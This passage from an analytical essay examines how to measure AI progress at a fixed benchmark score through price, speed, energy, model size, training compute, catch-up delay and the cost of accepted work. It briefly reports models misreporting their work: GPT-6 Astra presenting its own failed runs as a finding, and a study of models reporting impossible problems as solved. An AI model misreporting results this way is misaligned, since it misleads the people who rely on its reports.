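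For the same reason, the fastest rates are weak evidence of technical progress. Epoch AI's trends of 180- to 900-fold a year each lasted less than nine months, so one developer's decision to accept less profit could explain much of the annual rate. A price series is better evidence if it runs for several years, several providers compete to sell the same models, and the price of renting chips is known throughout. Even then, it measures progress in the cheapest way to pass one test, which can be much faster than progress in the typical model.

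## Speed, energy and training compute at a fixed score

A markup changes the price of an answer but not the time, tokens or electricity it takes. One way to avoid markups is to measure a resource other than money at a fixed score. The formula for C(s, t) stays the same, but c(m, t) now stands for the seconds, tokens, joules or parameters that model m needs. Each resource needs its own series, because the fastest model that reaches a score may not be the smallest or the cheapest.

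Which resource to count depends on the question:

- **Time to answer** matters to anyone who has to wait, such as a programmer working with an AI agent.
- **Tokens used** affect both the cost of an answer and the wait for it.
- **Energy per answer** matters for power supply and battery life.
- **Model size**, in parameters, determines which devices can hold the model.
- **Training compute**, the amount of arithmetic it takes to build a model, helps show who else could afford to build one as good.
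- **Catch-up delay** is the time between the first model to reach a score and the first model of a cheaper class to do so, such as one that runs on a home computer. It shows how long an ability stays with a few companies.

### Speed and its price

The time to answer is roughly the wait for the first token plus the number of output tokens divided by the generation speed. Providers can often raise that speed, but each token then costs more. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) derives this trade-off from the properties of the chips that run the model.

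A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A single reading can serve a whole batch of users, each of whom gets their next token. Suppose a model has N parameters of p bytes each, and the chip reads B bytes and does C operations per second. For a batch of b users,

time per token = the larger of pN / B and 2Nb / C

The first term is the time for reading and the second is the time for arithmetic. Dividing the result by b gives the chip time per token, which determines the cost.

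One Nvidia H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, so each user gets about 200 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes less time than the reading until the batch reaches about 300 users, so each extra user up to that point lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone down and no longer lowers the cost.

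This formula implies no trade-off between cost and speed, since a batch of 300 is both the cheapest and the fastest. Real systems have a trade-off partly because the chip must also read stored data for each user's conversation. With Mistral Large 2 and a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the chip reads 36 gigabytes of this data per user for every new token. The model itself takes up 244 gigabytes, so once the batch exceeds about seven users, the chip reads more conversation data than model data.

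The other reason is that communication between chips takes time. To generate text faster than one chip allows, a provider splits the model across several chips, so that each reads only its own part. The chips then have to exchange results at every layer of the model, which takes longer for larger batches. Fast setups therefore use more chips per user, and each user pays for a larger share of the hardware.

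Erdil calculates two ways of running Llama 3 70B, with each chip rented at $2 an hour:

| | Faster setup | Cheaper setup |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each user | 83 | 69 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.70 | $0.52 |
| Chips | 13 | 8 |
| Users in a batch | 136 | 127 |
| Time to write 1,000 tokens | 12.0 seconds | 14.5 seconds |

Both setups run the same model, so they get the same benchmark score. Switching from the faster setup to the cheaper one cuts the cost by 26% and makes the user wait 20% longer. If the cheapest provider made that switch, C(s, t) would fall even though the technology hadn't improved.

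Which of the two setups suits a buyer depends on how much the buyer values speed. Erdil found that speeds and prices on the market in 2024 made sense if buyers would pay up to about eight times as much per token for twice the speed. For such buyers, the lowest price is a poor measure of value.

Technology can also speed up a model's output with little change in price. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that pass a statistical test. The method doesn't change the quality of the output. If the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, the cheaper setup above speeds up from 69 to 95 tokens per second, but its cost falls only from $0.52 to $0.51, so a price series would show almost none of the improvement.

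Smaller models also generate text faster. As a rule of thumb, an ordinary model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a model a tenth as large is about three times as fast. Newer chips have helped less, with each Nvidia generation from the V100 to the H100 raising speed by only about 25% at a fixed cost per token.

Public speed data mostly track particular models or chips, not a fixed score. InferenceX, a benchmark described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, compares chips and serving software, including on long, multi-step coding tasks. It began as InferenceMAX, whose basic measures were tokens per second per chip and per user. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that output per chip is highest when the chip serves many users at once.

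*The Price of Progress* follows only the cheapest provider, so its series doesn't show whether people wait longer for the cheaper answers. Tracking answer time would require each model's score, token count and speed from the same provider, and no public series appears to combine all three.

### Fewer tokens for the same score

Token counts are easier to find. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens for the test. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million.

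That is 8.6 times fewer tokens in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. If both models generated tokens at the same speed, GPT-5.2 would finish in about a ninth of the time.

At the same pace, the number of tokens would fall 25-fold in a year and the cost fivefold. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the fall in cost is at the low end of Epoch AI's very rough overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

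Anthropic, for instance, made Claude Sonnet 4 reason in far fewer words than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out any steps. But that ability may depend partly on the model's size, and a larger model does more computation for each token. So when the token count falls, computation can fall by less, or even rise.

### Energy per answer

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that people can run on their own machines, and divided each model's success rate by the average power the chip drew. The questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, a large set of reasoning problems and two knowledge tests. On the chat questions, a model succeeded if another AI model judged its answer at least as good as that of a much larger model.

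They paired the best local model of each year with a leading chip. The average power follows from their figures:

| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 watts |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 watts |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 watts |

Success per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, with a higher success rate contributing a factor of 3.1 and lower power a factor of only 1.7. Because the success rate changed, this isn't a measure at a fixed score. It is also limited by the benchmark's maximum score. A perfect score would raise the 2025 figure by only another 1.4-fold, after which all further progress would have to come from lower power.

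A chip that draws less power can still use more energy per answer if it takes longer. Success per joule of energy rose 18-fold, which combines a higher success rate with a 5.9-fold fall in energy per question. The energy needed to match the 2023 score probably fell even further, because a model that only has to answer 23% of the questions correctly could be much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the whole 5.9-fold fall to better chips, which draw less power and finish sooner. Their software power readings can be off by 10% to 15%, which is small compared with these changes.

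The way a provider runs the model matters more. A data-centre chip that handled 64 questions at once (a batch size of 64) delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as one that handled them one at a time. An energy figure therefore means little without the batch size, and a laptop with one user can't batch questions this way.

### Model size and the densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure how much capability a model has for its size. They define a model's density as

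density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12/4, or 3.

To find the effective size, the researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They estimated how the error in predicting correct answers falls as models grow, and how benchmark scores rise as that error falls. They could then work backwards from a model's score to its error, and from the error to its effective size.

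Among 29 open-weight models released from February 2023 onwards, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the smallest model that reaches a given score shrinks about 12-fold a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral 7B, roughly matched it with 35% of the parameters.

The rate warrants caution. Several of the researchers work for ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM, and the reference models were trained on MiniCPM's training text. A MiniCPM model is also one of the densest in the study. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that contamination inflates some scores. The method also becomes unstable near a benchmark's ceiling, where the curve is so flat that one extra point can correspond to a huge increase in effective size.

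A smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. Much of the gain in density came from more and better training text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model half the size trained on ten times as much text takes five times as much compute.

The law also fails for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested this in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If density had doubled every 3.5 months here too, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 points a year. They gained about 1.6 points a year, too little to distinguish from zero.

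The study shows that newer models need fewer parameters to reason but don't store more facts in each one. On a benchmark that depends on obscure facts, the smallest model that reaches a given score may therefore hardly shrink, unless it can look things up. The study's claim to have falsified the densing law is too strong, because Xiao and colleagues used other tests, mostly of reasoning and coding.

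### Training to a fixed target

Researchers compared training runs at a fixed score well before anyone compared the price of answers that way. DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that began in 2017, ranked entries by the time and money they needed to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. DAWNBench also ranked trained models by how quickly and cheaply they could classify one image at that accuracy, and the cost ranking used a measure very close to C(s, t).

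MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, adopted the idea in 2018. It measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. In the main division everyone trains the same model, so the results mostly reflect chips and software, not new model designs.

Counting arithmetic operations instead of hours has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the gain from faster chips. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated how much computation it took to train an image classifier to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year.

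The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues in 2024. Using data from 2012 to 2023, they found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It applies the method Epoch AI used for prices to training compute, with levels of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as thresholds. The median across the levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is close to 60-fold.

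Much of the difference from the older threefold estimate arises because the newer one uses test scores of finished models, which include gains from post-training, the later stage in which models learn to follow instructions and reason. The newer estimate's compute figures mostly leave out that stage, which probably used a small part of the total compute for most of these models but could raise scores a great deal.

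Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to answering. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher when it reasoned. But it cost more to evaluate, because its price per token was about the same and it generated far more tokens.

Distillation from a stronger model also helps newer models, and the estimate doesn't count the compute that went into the stronger one. Leaving it out is reasonable for predicting how soon others can match a given score, since the stronger model already exists, but misleading for estimating how much compute it would take to reach the score from scratch.

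Some of the remaining difference is probably error. Later models may have had more training aimed at the tests, and picking the lowest compute estimate at each level favours models whose compute is underestimated. A trend can also be distorted if its first model used unusually large amounts of compute. At one level the series starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The fitted rate for that level is about 30,000-fold a year, which overstates how much methods improved in that week.

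Dropping two very large models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the weighted average from nearly 60-fold to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold. The median is therefore the better figure. MIRI forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, reports efficiency gains that are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. A direct comparison of training compute at fixed levels of capability gave a median gain of about 10-fold a year, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes this method as unreliable. The training compute needed to catch up with an existing model seems likely to fall by well over threefold a year, but it is unclear from the data whether the rate is nearer 10-fold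 or 60-fold.

### How long cheaper models take to catch up

Measuring catch-up delay requires only scores and release dates, not estimates of cost or compute. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

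The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so a gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months. The scores are also uncertain (146 to 158 for GPT-5 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5), so the delay for any single model could be quite different from the average.

The delay also depends on the field, and the lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity is longer than this average.

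An open-weight model can be far too large for a home computer, but in 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, then in about four months anyone with enough hardware will be able to run a model that reaches a score only a closed model reaches today, and within a year someone with a good gaming computer will be able to do the same.

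Counting from release dates can understate how far behind other developers are. If a company finishes a closed model and tests it privately for three months before releasing it, the measured delay is three months too short.

### Market pricing and what outsiders can check

| Measure | Does market pricing affect it? | What can an outsider see for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer | Yes | Prices and billed tokens |
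| Time to answer | Partly, because providers choose how much speed to sell | Anyone with access can time it |
| Tokens used | Not directly | The bill gives the count |
| Energy per answer | Not directly, but it depends on batch size | Very little |
| Model size | No | Only estimates, unless the developer publishes it |
| Training compute | No | Only estimates, often rough |
| Catch-up delay | No, but it depends on release decisions | Scores and release dates |

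Energy, size and training compute come closest to measuring the technology itself, but they are the hardest to observe. Outsiders can measure a model's energy use by running it on their own chips, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues did, but only if its weights are open. Epoch AI marks its training compute figure for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as "confident" and its figure for GPT-5 as "speculative", and it gives no figure for many other closed models.

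The main purpose of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is to use the flat trend in factual recall to estimate the size of closed models. If the number of facts a model knows depends on its parameter count and hardly at all on its release date, its score on a quiz can give a rough idea of its size. The estimate assumes that closed models store facts about as efficiently as the open-weight models in the study, which outsiders can't confirm.

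Response times can help check whether prices reflect the cost of computation. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. The difference could reflect computing costs or just a pricing decision. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* therefore measured how the wait for the first token grows with prompt length. A longer wait suggests more computation, though the provider may also have been busy or have assigned fewer chips to the job.

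## Whether equal scores mean equal capability

Every series so far, whether in dollars, tokens or parameters, depends on the assumption that two models with the same score are interchangeable. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.0004 per question, is based on the assumption that Luna could do what o3 could. If Luna matched o3 only on the benchmark's 198 questions, the 725-fold fall is mostly in the price of reaching that score on GPQA Diamond.

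The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. If benchmarks overstate the capability of old and new models by the same amount, the trend is still accurate. But the trend exaggerates the fall in cost if benchmarks overstate the capability of newer, cheaper models more, and there are several reasons to think they might.

### Contamination and training for the test

GPQA came out in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4, so GPT-4 can't have trained on the published questions, but later models could have. Developers can also train for a test without using its questions, for example by generating thousands of similar science problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to a school teaching to the SAT. A model trained this way may have real skill, but that skill can be narrower than the same score implied for an older model.

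Suppose these two effects add 5 points to the score of every model newer than GPT-4o. A fair series for GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond would then count a newer model only if it scored at least 58%. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, that rules out Phi 4, which scored 53% in December 2024 at $0.12 per million tokens. The cheapest remaining model is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out eight weeks later and scored 62% at $0.18 per million tokens.

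Correcting for a constant boost therefore delays each low price by the time cheap models need to gain those points, but it doesn't change the long-run rate. That rate is too high only if the boost keeps growing. In a short series, though, even a small delay matters. Calculated from the first and last prices alone, the price falls about 1,150-fold a year without the correction and 160-fold with it.

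Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that its 2025 price data are probably unusually vulnerable to contamination and to training aimed at benchmarks.

Zhu looked for contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in the price index. On nine of them, Zhu could compare models from different years that had the same overall capability. These models scored differently on six of the nine, so something besides capability was affecting those scores. Contamination would have this effect, but so could other differences between years, such as more training in mathematics.

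Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year without those six benchmarks. Including them gives a fall of 1.7- to 2.4-fold a year, depending on how one handles errors in the capability estimates. Under the method Zhu chose in advance, the difference could be due to chance.

This result doesn't apply directly to C(s, t), because dropping the benchmarks mainly shrank the estimated price gap between more and less capable models, and a threshold series doesn't use that gap.

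### Narrow strengths

Matching a model on one test can be far cheaper than matching it on another. In mid-December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, matched GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond for $0.12 per million tokens. It also beat GPT-4o on MATH-500, by 81% to 79%. But GPT-4o scored 87% on MMLU, and Phi 4 isn't among the models that reach 86% in Epoch AI's data. The cheapest model with 87% at that time was Llama 3.1 405B at $3.50, 29 times the price of Phi 4.

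This fits the earlier evidence that small models hold fewer facts, since MMLU covers 57 subjects. Phi 4 may have narrowly missed 86%, because the data show only that its MMLU score was between 68% and 86%.

One safeguard is to hold several scores fixed at once. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 50% on GPQA Diamond, so a buyer who wanted to match GPT-4o on both tests had to pay at least $4.38, the price of a later version of GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, beat GPT-4o on both tests and in Chatbot Arena for $0.18, so the price of matching GPT-4o on all three had fallen 42-fold in under nine months. Phi 4, whose strengths were narrower, had reached nearly the same price eight weeks earlier.

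People often suspect that a distilled model, a small model that learns from a larger one's answers, picks up exam-style reasoning without the rest of the larger model's ability. Epoch AI's February post describes heavily distilled models as "more brittle overall" and says the fast fall in cost might partly be an artefact of benchmarks, on which these models do disproportionately well. It also suggests that below some size, no amount of distillation will make a model a strong agent, one that can carry out long tasks with tools. The post gives no measurements for these claims, so they are informed impressions.

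GPQA Diamond also doesn't measure how well a model handles long documents or uses software, because its questions are short and don't require software. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in the test of office work described below, but according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, Astra's clearest strength is operating a computer through its screen, while Fable 5.1 is strongest at sustained work with many tools.

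### Reliability and long tasks

A small model and a large one that both score 75% on GPQA Diamond may still differ widely on longer tasks. Suppose a chemist gives each a job with 40 steps that include reading papers, noting the reaction conditions and planning a synthesis, and any mistake spoils the result. If the large model gets 99% of the steps right and the small one gets 95%, the large model completes 67% of such jobs and the small one 13%.

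Their GPQA Diamond scores could easily fail to reflect this difference. Each question is scored separately, and both models miss a quarter of them, mostly because the questions are hard. The small model could make a few more careless mistakes but still get the same score because it happens to know the answers to a few more hard questions.

The step rates in this example are invented, but real models with equal average scores do differ in reliability. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test based on four decades of satellite images, AI agents answered 226 questions about land three times each. Three of the models had almost exactly the same average:

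| Model | Average score | Right all three times | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 73% | 88% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 68% | 90% |

A buyer who asks each question once gets about the same number of right answers from all three models. Astra's answers are more predictable, so the buyer can learn which kinds of question to trust it with. DeepSeek Flash is better for someone who can recognise a right answer and is willing to ask three times. The test appeared in November 2026, so contamination is unlikely to explain the scores.

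Smaller models were much less consistent. The six leading models each gave both right and wrong answers on 11 to 28 questions, compared with 83 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Luna. But this comparison doesn't hold the score fixed. Haiku averaged 62% and Luna 40%, and a model with an average near the middle of the scale has more room for mixed results.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (October 2026) found a similar gap between two models from one company. It used 25 solvable problems at one level of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three runs. The uncertainty ranges for their first-run scores overlapped, so a single run couldn't clearly separate the models. Those ranges are wide because there were so few problems, so the models may not have been equal even on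 a single run.

Given differences like these, a cost series could count a question as solved only if a model gets it right several times.

### Tests that are harder to train for

*Inference costs for hard coding tasks* reports that the cost of a fixed score on WeirdML, a test of unusual coding tasks, halves every two months. That is at least as fast as the fall on ordinary science and mathematics tests. If contamination explained most of the fall, the cost should fall more slowly on WeirdML, where memorised answers are of little use.

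Chatbot Arena gives similar support, since users write their own questions and the price of a given score fell about as fast there as on other tests. Neither test settles whether equal scores mean equal capability, because developers train heavily on code and Arena voters judge single conversations rather than long tasks. Still, leaked questions alone can't explain price drops this large.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a fixed score fell more slowly on game puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) than in mathematics (16- to 19-fold). Contamination could explain the difference, since mathematics problems and their solutions are widely available online and developers have good reason to train models on them, though chess puzzles with solutions are easy to find online too.

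A simpler explanation is that developers have worked hard to improve models at mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much less hard to improve them at chess. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, has only more recently spread beyond mathematics and coding. The gain in mathematics can be real without carrying over to games. Zhu's data fit this explanation. Models' skill at chess puzzles was almost unrelated to their overall capability, with a rank correlation of 0.098, compared with a median of 0.728 across the five tests that Zhu checked question by question.

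Models can also improve quickly at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs. That is a change in the best result, not in the cost of reaching a fixed score.

The difference between games and mathematics is therefore weak evidence of contamination, but it allows a rough stress test. Even if contamination caused the whole difference and did not affect the games, costs would still have fallen 7- to 10-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is between two thirds and five sixths of the fall in mathematics. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write new mathematics problems of the same difficulty and check whether the cheap models still match the old expensive ones.

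Roodman and Bye judge their numbers to be reasonably representative but inexact. That seems fair for tasks that resemble test questions, but there is much less evidence that it holds for long, open-ended work.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they apply to staff, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

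The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. According to Hong and colleagues, a manager would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and the mistake would have taken a lot of work to discover later.

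*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included two newer models that have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In one respect, the test makes progress look slower than it is. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the organisers remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

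The test also covers leading models, so it doesn't compare an old expensive model with a new cheap one. It shows how far a model with a high benchmark score can fall short of acceptable work, but a cheap model with the same score might fall short by the same amount or by more. Giving these tasks to pairs of models with equal benchmark scores and very different prices would show directly whether equal scores mean equal capability.

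### The cost of an accepted task

A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, noted that in practice businesses also pay for retries, the software around the model, checking, and the person who signs off on the result. Mira expects the cost of a completed, checkable task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

If every rejected attempt leads to another one,

cost per accepted task = (model cost per attempt + review cost per attempt) / share of attempts accepted

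This is Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass with the cost of review added. It assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that each new attempt has the same chance of success.

Suppose an attempt at the chemist's 40-step job costs $10 with the large model and $0.50 with the small one. If review were free, an accepted result would cost about $15 from the large model and $4 from the small one. If each review costs $20, the large model's result costs $45 and the small one's costs $160, because the chemist has to read nearly eight of its attempts on average to find a good one. The large model is cheaper per accepted result once a review costs more than about $1.80.

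Asking the model whether it succeeded can't replace reviewing its work because, as the title of the engineering study states, a model can identify a problem as impossible and still report it as solved.

Review can also take much less time than checking every result. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system gave 247 programming students 546 oral exams. The model cost at most $1.37 per exam on average. Staff spent two to three hours per exercise reviewing the topics and about 40 hours running the system over the semester. For three exercises, that came to about 48 hours, while human examiners would have spent 146 hours on the exams alone.

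At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, staff time costs $2.64 per sitting, and the finished examination costs about $4 in total. If the model became 13 times cheaper and nothing else changed, that total would fall by only about a third, to $2.74.

No one checked grades before the system recorded them. Students appealed 23 times across 461 graded results, and 13 of those appeals arose from one recurring error. Relying on appeals takes little effort, but it is an incomplete form of review because a student whose grade is too high has no reason to complain.

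The standard for acceptance matters as much as the price of review. In *VeriMath* (2026), mathematics teachers judged AI-written exam questions without knowing which system had produced them. A question passed only if it was correct, matched the curriculum, and scored at least 4 out of 5 for both difficulty and clarity. Most questions were correct, but far fewer passed. A cost series based on correctness alone would have counted many questions that the teachers wouldn't use.

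To follow the cost of accepted work over time, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect real jobs, with a written standard for acceptance, and keep them private.
2. Run each model with its tools and record the whole bill, including failed attempts.
3. Have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model made them, and record how long they take to check and repair each one.
4. Price that time at a fixed wage, add the cost of setting up the system, and divide the total by the number of accepted results.
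5. Repeat this with new models, using the same standard and similar new jobs, and take the lowest cost at each date.

The second step is difficult because the cost of a task depends on how the user writes the prompt, the effort setting, the software that runs the model, and how much of the input the provider has already stored and sells at a discount. A comparison would have to record all of these or hold them fixed. eWeek describes two reviewers, DataCamp and MindStudio, who reached contradictory conclusions about the costs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

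Nobody appears to have published a series like this. The closest ones each leave out something important:

- CatalystNeuro's thirtyfold yearly fall uses the cost per task in a set of benchmarks. It includes long tasks but no human review.
- Zhu multiplies each model's price by the tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws its earlier result on this price per completed task, because the data don't establish it. Zhu's three estimates now range from a 1.6-fold yearly fall to a 2.2-fold yearly rise, and none can be told apart from no change.
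- The Remote Labor Index tracks how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, but it is a success rate with no cost attached. In a repost by Human Progress, its makers put the best agent's rate at 2.5% when they released the test and describe it as rising rapidly since.

The cost of accepted work can fall quickly while models go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. At that 2.5% success rate, a client would have to review an average of 40 projects to find an acceptable one. If each review takes half an hour at $40 an hour, reviewing alone would cost $800. At a 25% success rate it would cost $80, even if the models hadn't become any cheaper. Once nearly every attempt is acceptable, each project still needs a $20 review, which cheaper tokens can't reduce.

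## Whether cheaper old scores can stand in for new frontier scores

Even a perfect series for the cost of accepted work would cover only work that some model can already do. A frontier score, the best that any model has reached, shows what models have newly become able to do. In practice, old abilities have become cheaper while new ones have appeared. Imagining the two happening separately helps test whether a fall in cost is evidence of growing ability.

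### Two imagined worlds

Suppose that on some benchmark a score of 40% costs $0.10 per question and the record score, 60%, costs $1. Progress could make every existing score ten times cheaper each year without any model ever beating 60%. It could instead bring new abilities, with a model reaching 80% at $10 per question within two years while the old scores keep their prices.

| | At the start | Falling prices, after two years | New abilities, after two years |
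|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 40% | $0.10 | $0.001 | $0.10 |
| Cost of 60% | $1 | $0.01 | $1 |
| Cost of 80% | Not available | Not available | $10 |
| Record score | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Best score for $0.10 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Best score for $10 | 60% | 60% | 80% |

In the world of falling prices, everything has become a hundred times cheaper, but someone who tracks only the record score sees no progress. Tracking only the cost of scoring 40% and 60% misses the progress in the world of new abilities. A score of 80% eventually has a price there, but no earlier price to compare it with.

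A cost series also doesn't show progress towards a task that no model has yet completed. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. One of these tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. If an earlier model had improved from 10 steps to 25, its score would have risen, but there would still have been no cost to record for a complete attack.

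### When the two measures convert

Cost at a fixed score would be enough to describe ability if each new generation of models made every score cheaper by the same factor. On a chart of score against the logarithm of spending, the new generation's curve would then be the old curve shifted left. METR (2026) states this condition in a note on measuring AI agents but gives a reason to doubt it. New models seem to gain most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

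McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern when they compared three successive versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5. The newer models did better at large budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, and less because they used fewer tokens.

Where the condition does hold, one measure gives the other. Suppose that

logit(score) = a + g × t + p × ln(cost)

Here t is the date in years, g is the yearly gain in logit at the same spending, and p is the gain in logit for each unit increase in ln(cost). If the score stays fixed, ln(cost) falls by g/p each year, so the cost falls by a factor of exp(g/p) each year.

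*The Price of Progress* fits an equation of this form to models on the price-performance frontier. For GPQA Diamond, g is 0.68 and the coefficient on log cost is 0.57. If the logarithms are natural, these values imply that cost falls 3.3-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold in the study's direct regression of cost on score and date.

The study writes only "log" for cost, but its results fit only if it used base 10. The two regressions use the same data, so multiplying the slope of score on log cost by the slope of log cost on score gives the share of variation that the two have in common after accounting for the date. That share can't exceed 1. The published coefficients give about 1.2 with natural logarithms and 0.80 with base 10. Adding cost to the score regression also explains 80% of the variation that the date leaves unexplained, which matches the base-10 figure. The results for the other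 two benchmarks also support base 10.

The 0.57 is therefore the gain from a tenfold increase in cost, and the fall is 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16-fold a year:

| Benchmark | Annual factor, direct regression | Annual factor, converted from the score regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 16 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 29 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 17 |

The two columns differ because models with the same cost and date can get different scores. Each regression treats this scatter as error in the variable it predicts, which flattens the fitted line. In the score regression, the flatter line makes extra spending seem to buy little, so a higher score looks expensive, while in the cost regression it makes a higher score seem to add little to the cost, so the score looks cheap.

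The coefficients imply that frontier models gained 1.30 logits a year on GPQA Diamond while the cost of running the test on them rose about 12-fold. How much cheaper a fixed score became depends on what that gain would have cost without technical progress. Under the score regression, it would have cost about 190 times the original amount, and dividing by 12 gives a roughly 16-fold fall in the cost of a fixed score. Under the direct regression, it would have cost about 65 times the original amount, which gives the 5.3-fold fall.

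If both costs and scores contain error, the true rate probably lies between the two estimates. The same problem produced the wide range of estimates for WeirdML. So even when one measure should convert into the other, the result can be off by a factor of three.

### The rising cost of record scores

*The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year across its three benchmarks, even though prices per token generally fell. Both can happen at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but scoring one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The 3- to 18-fold range is uncertain because the study's samples include only seven record holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two tests.

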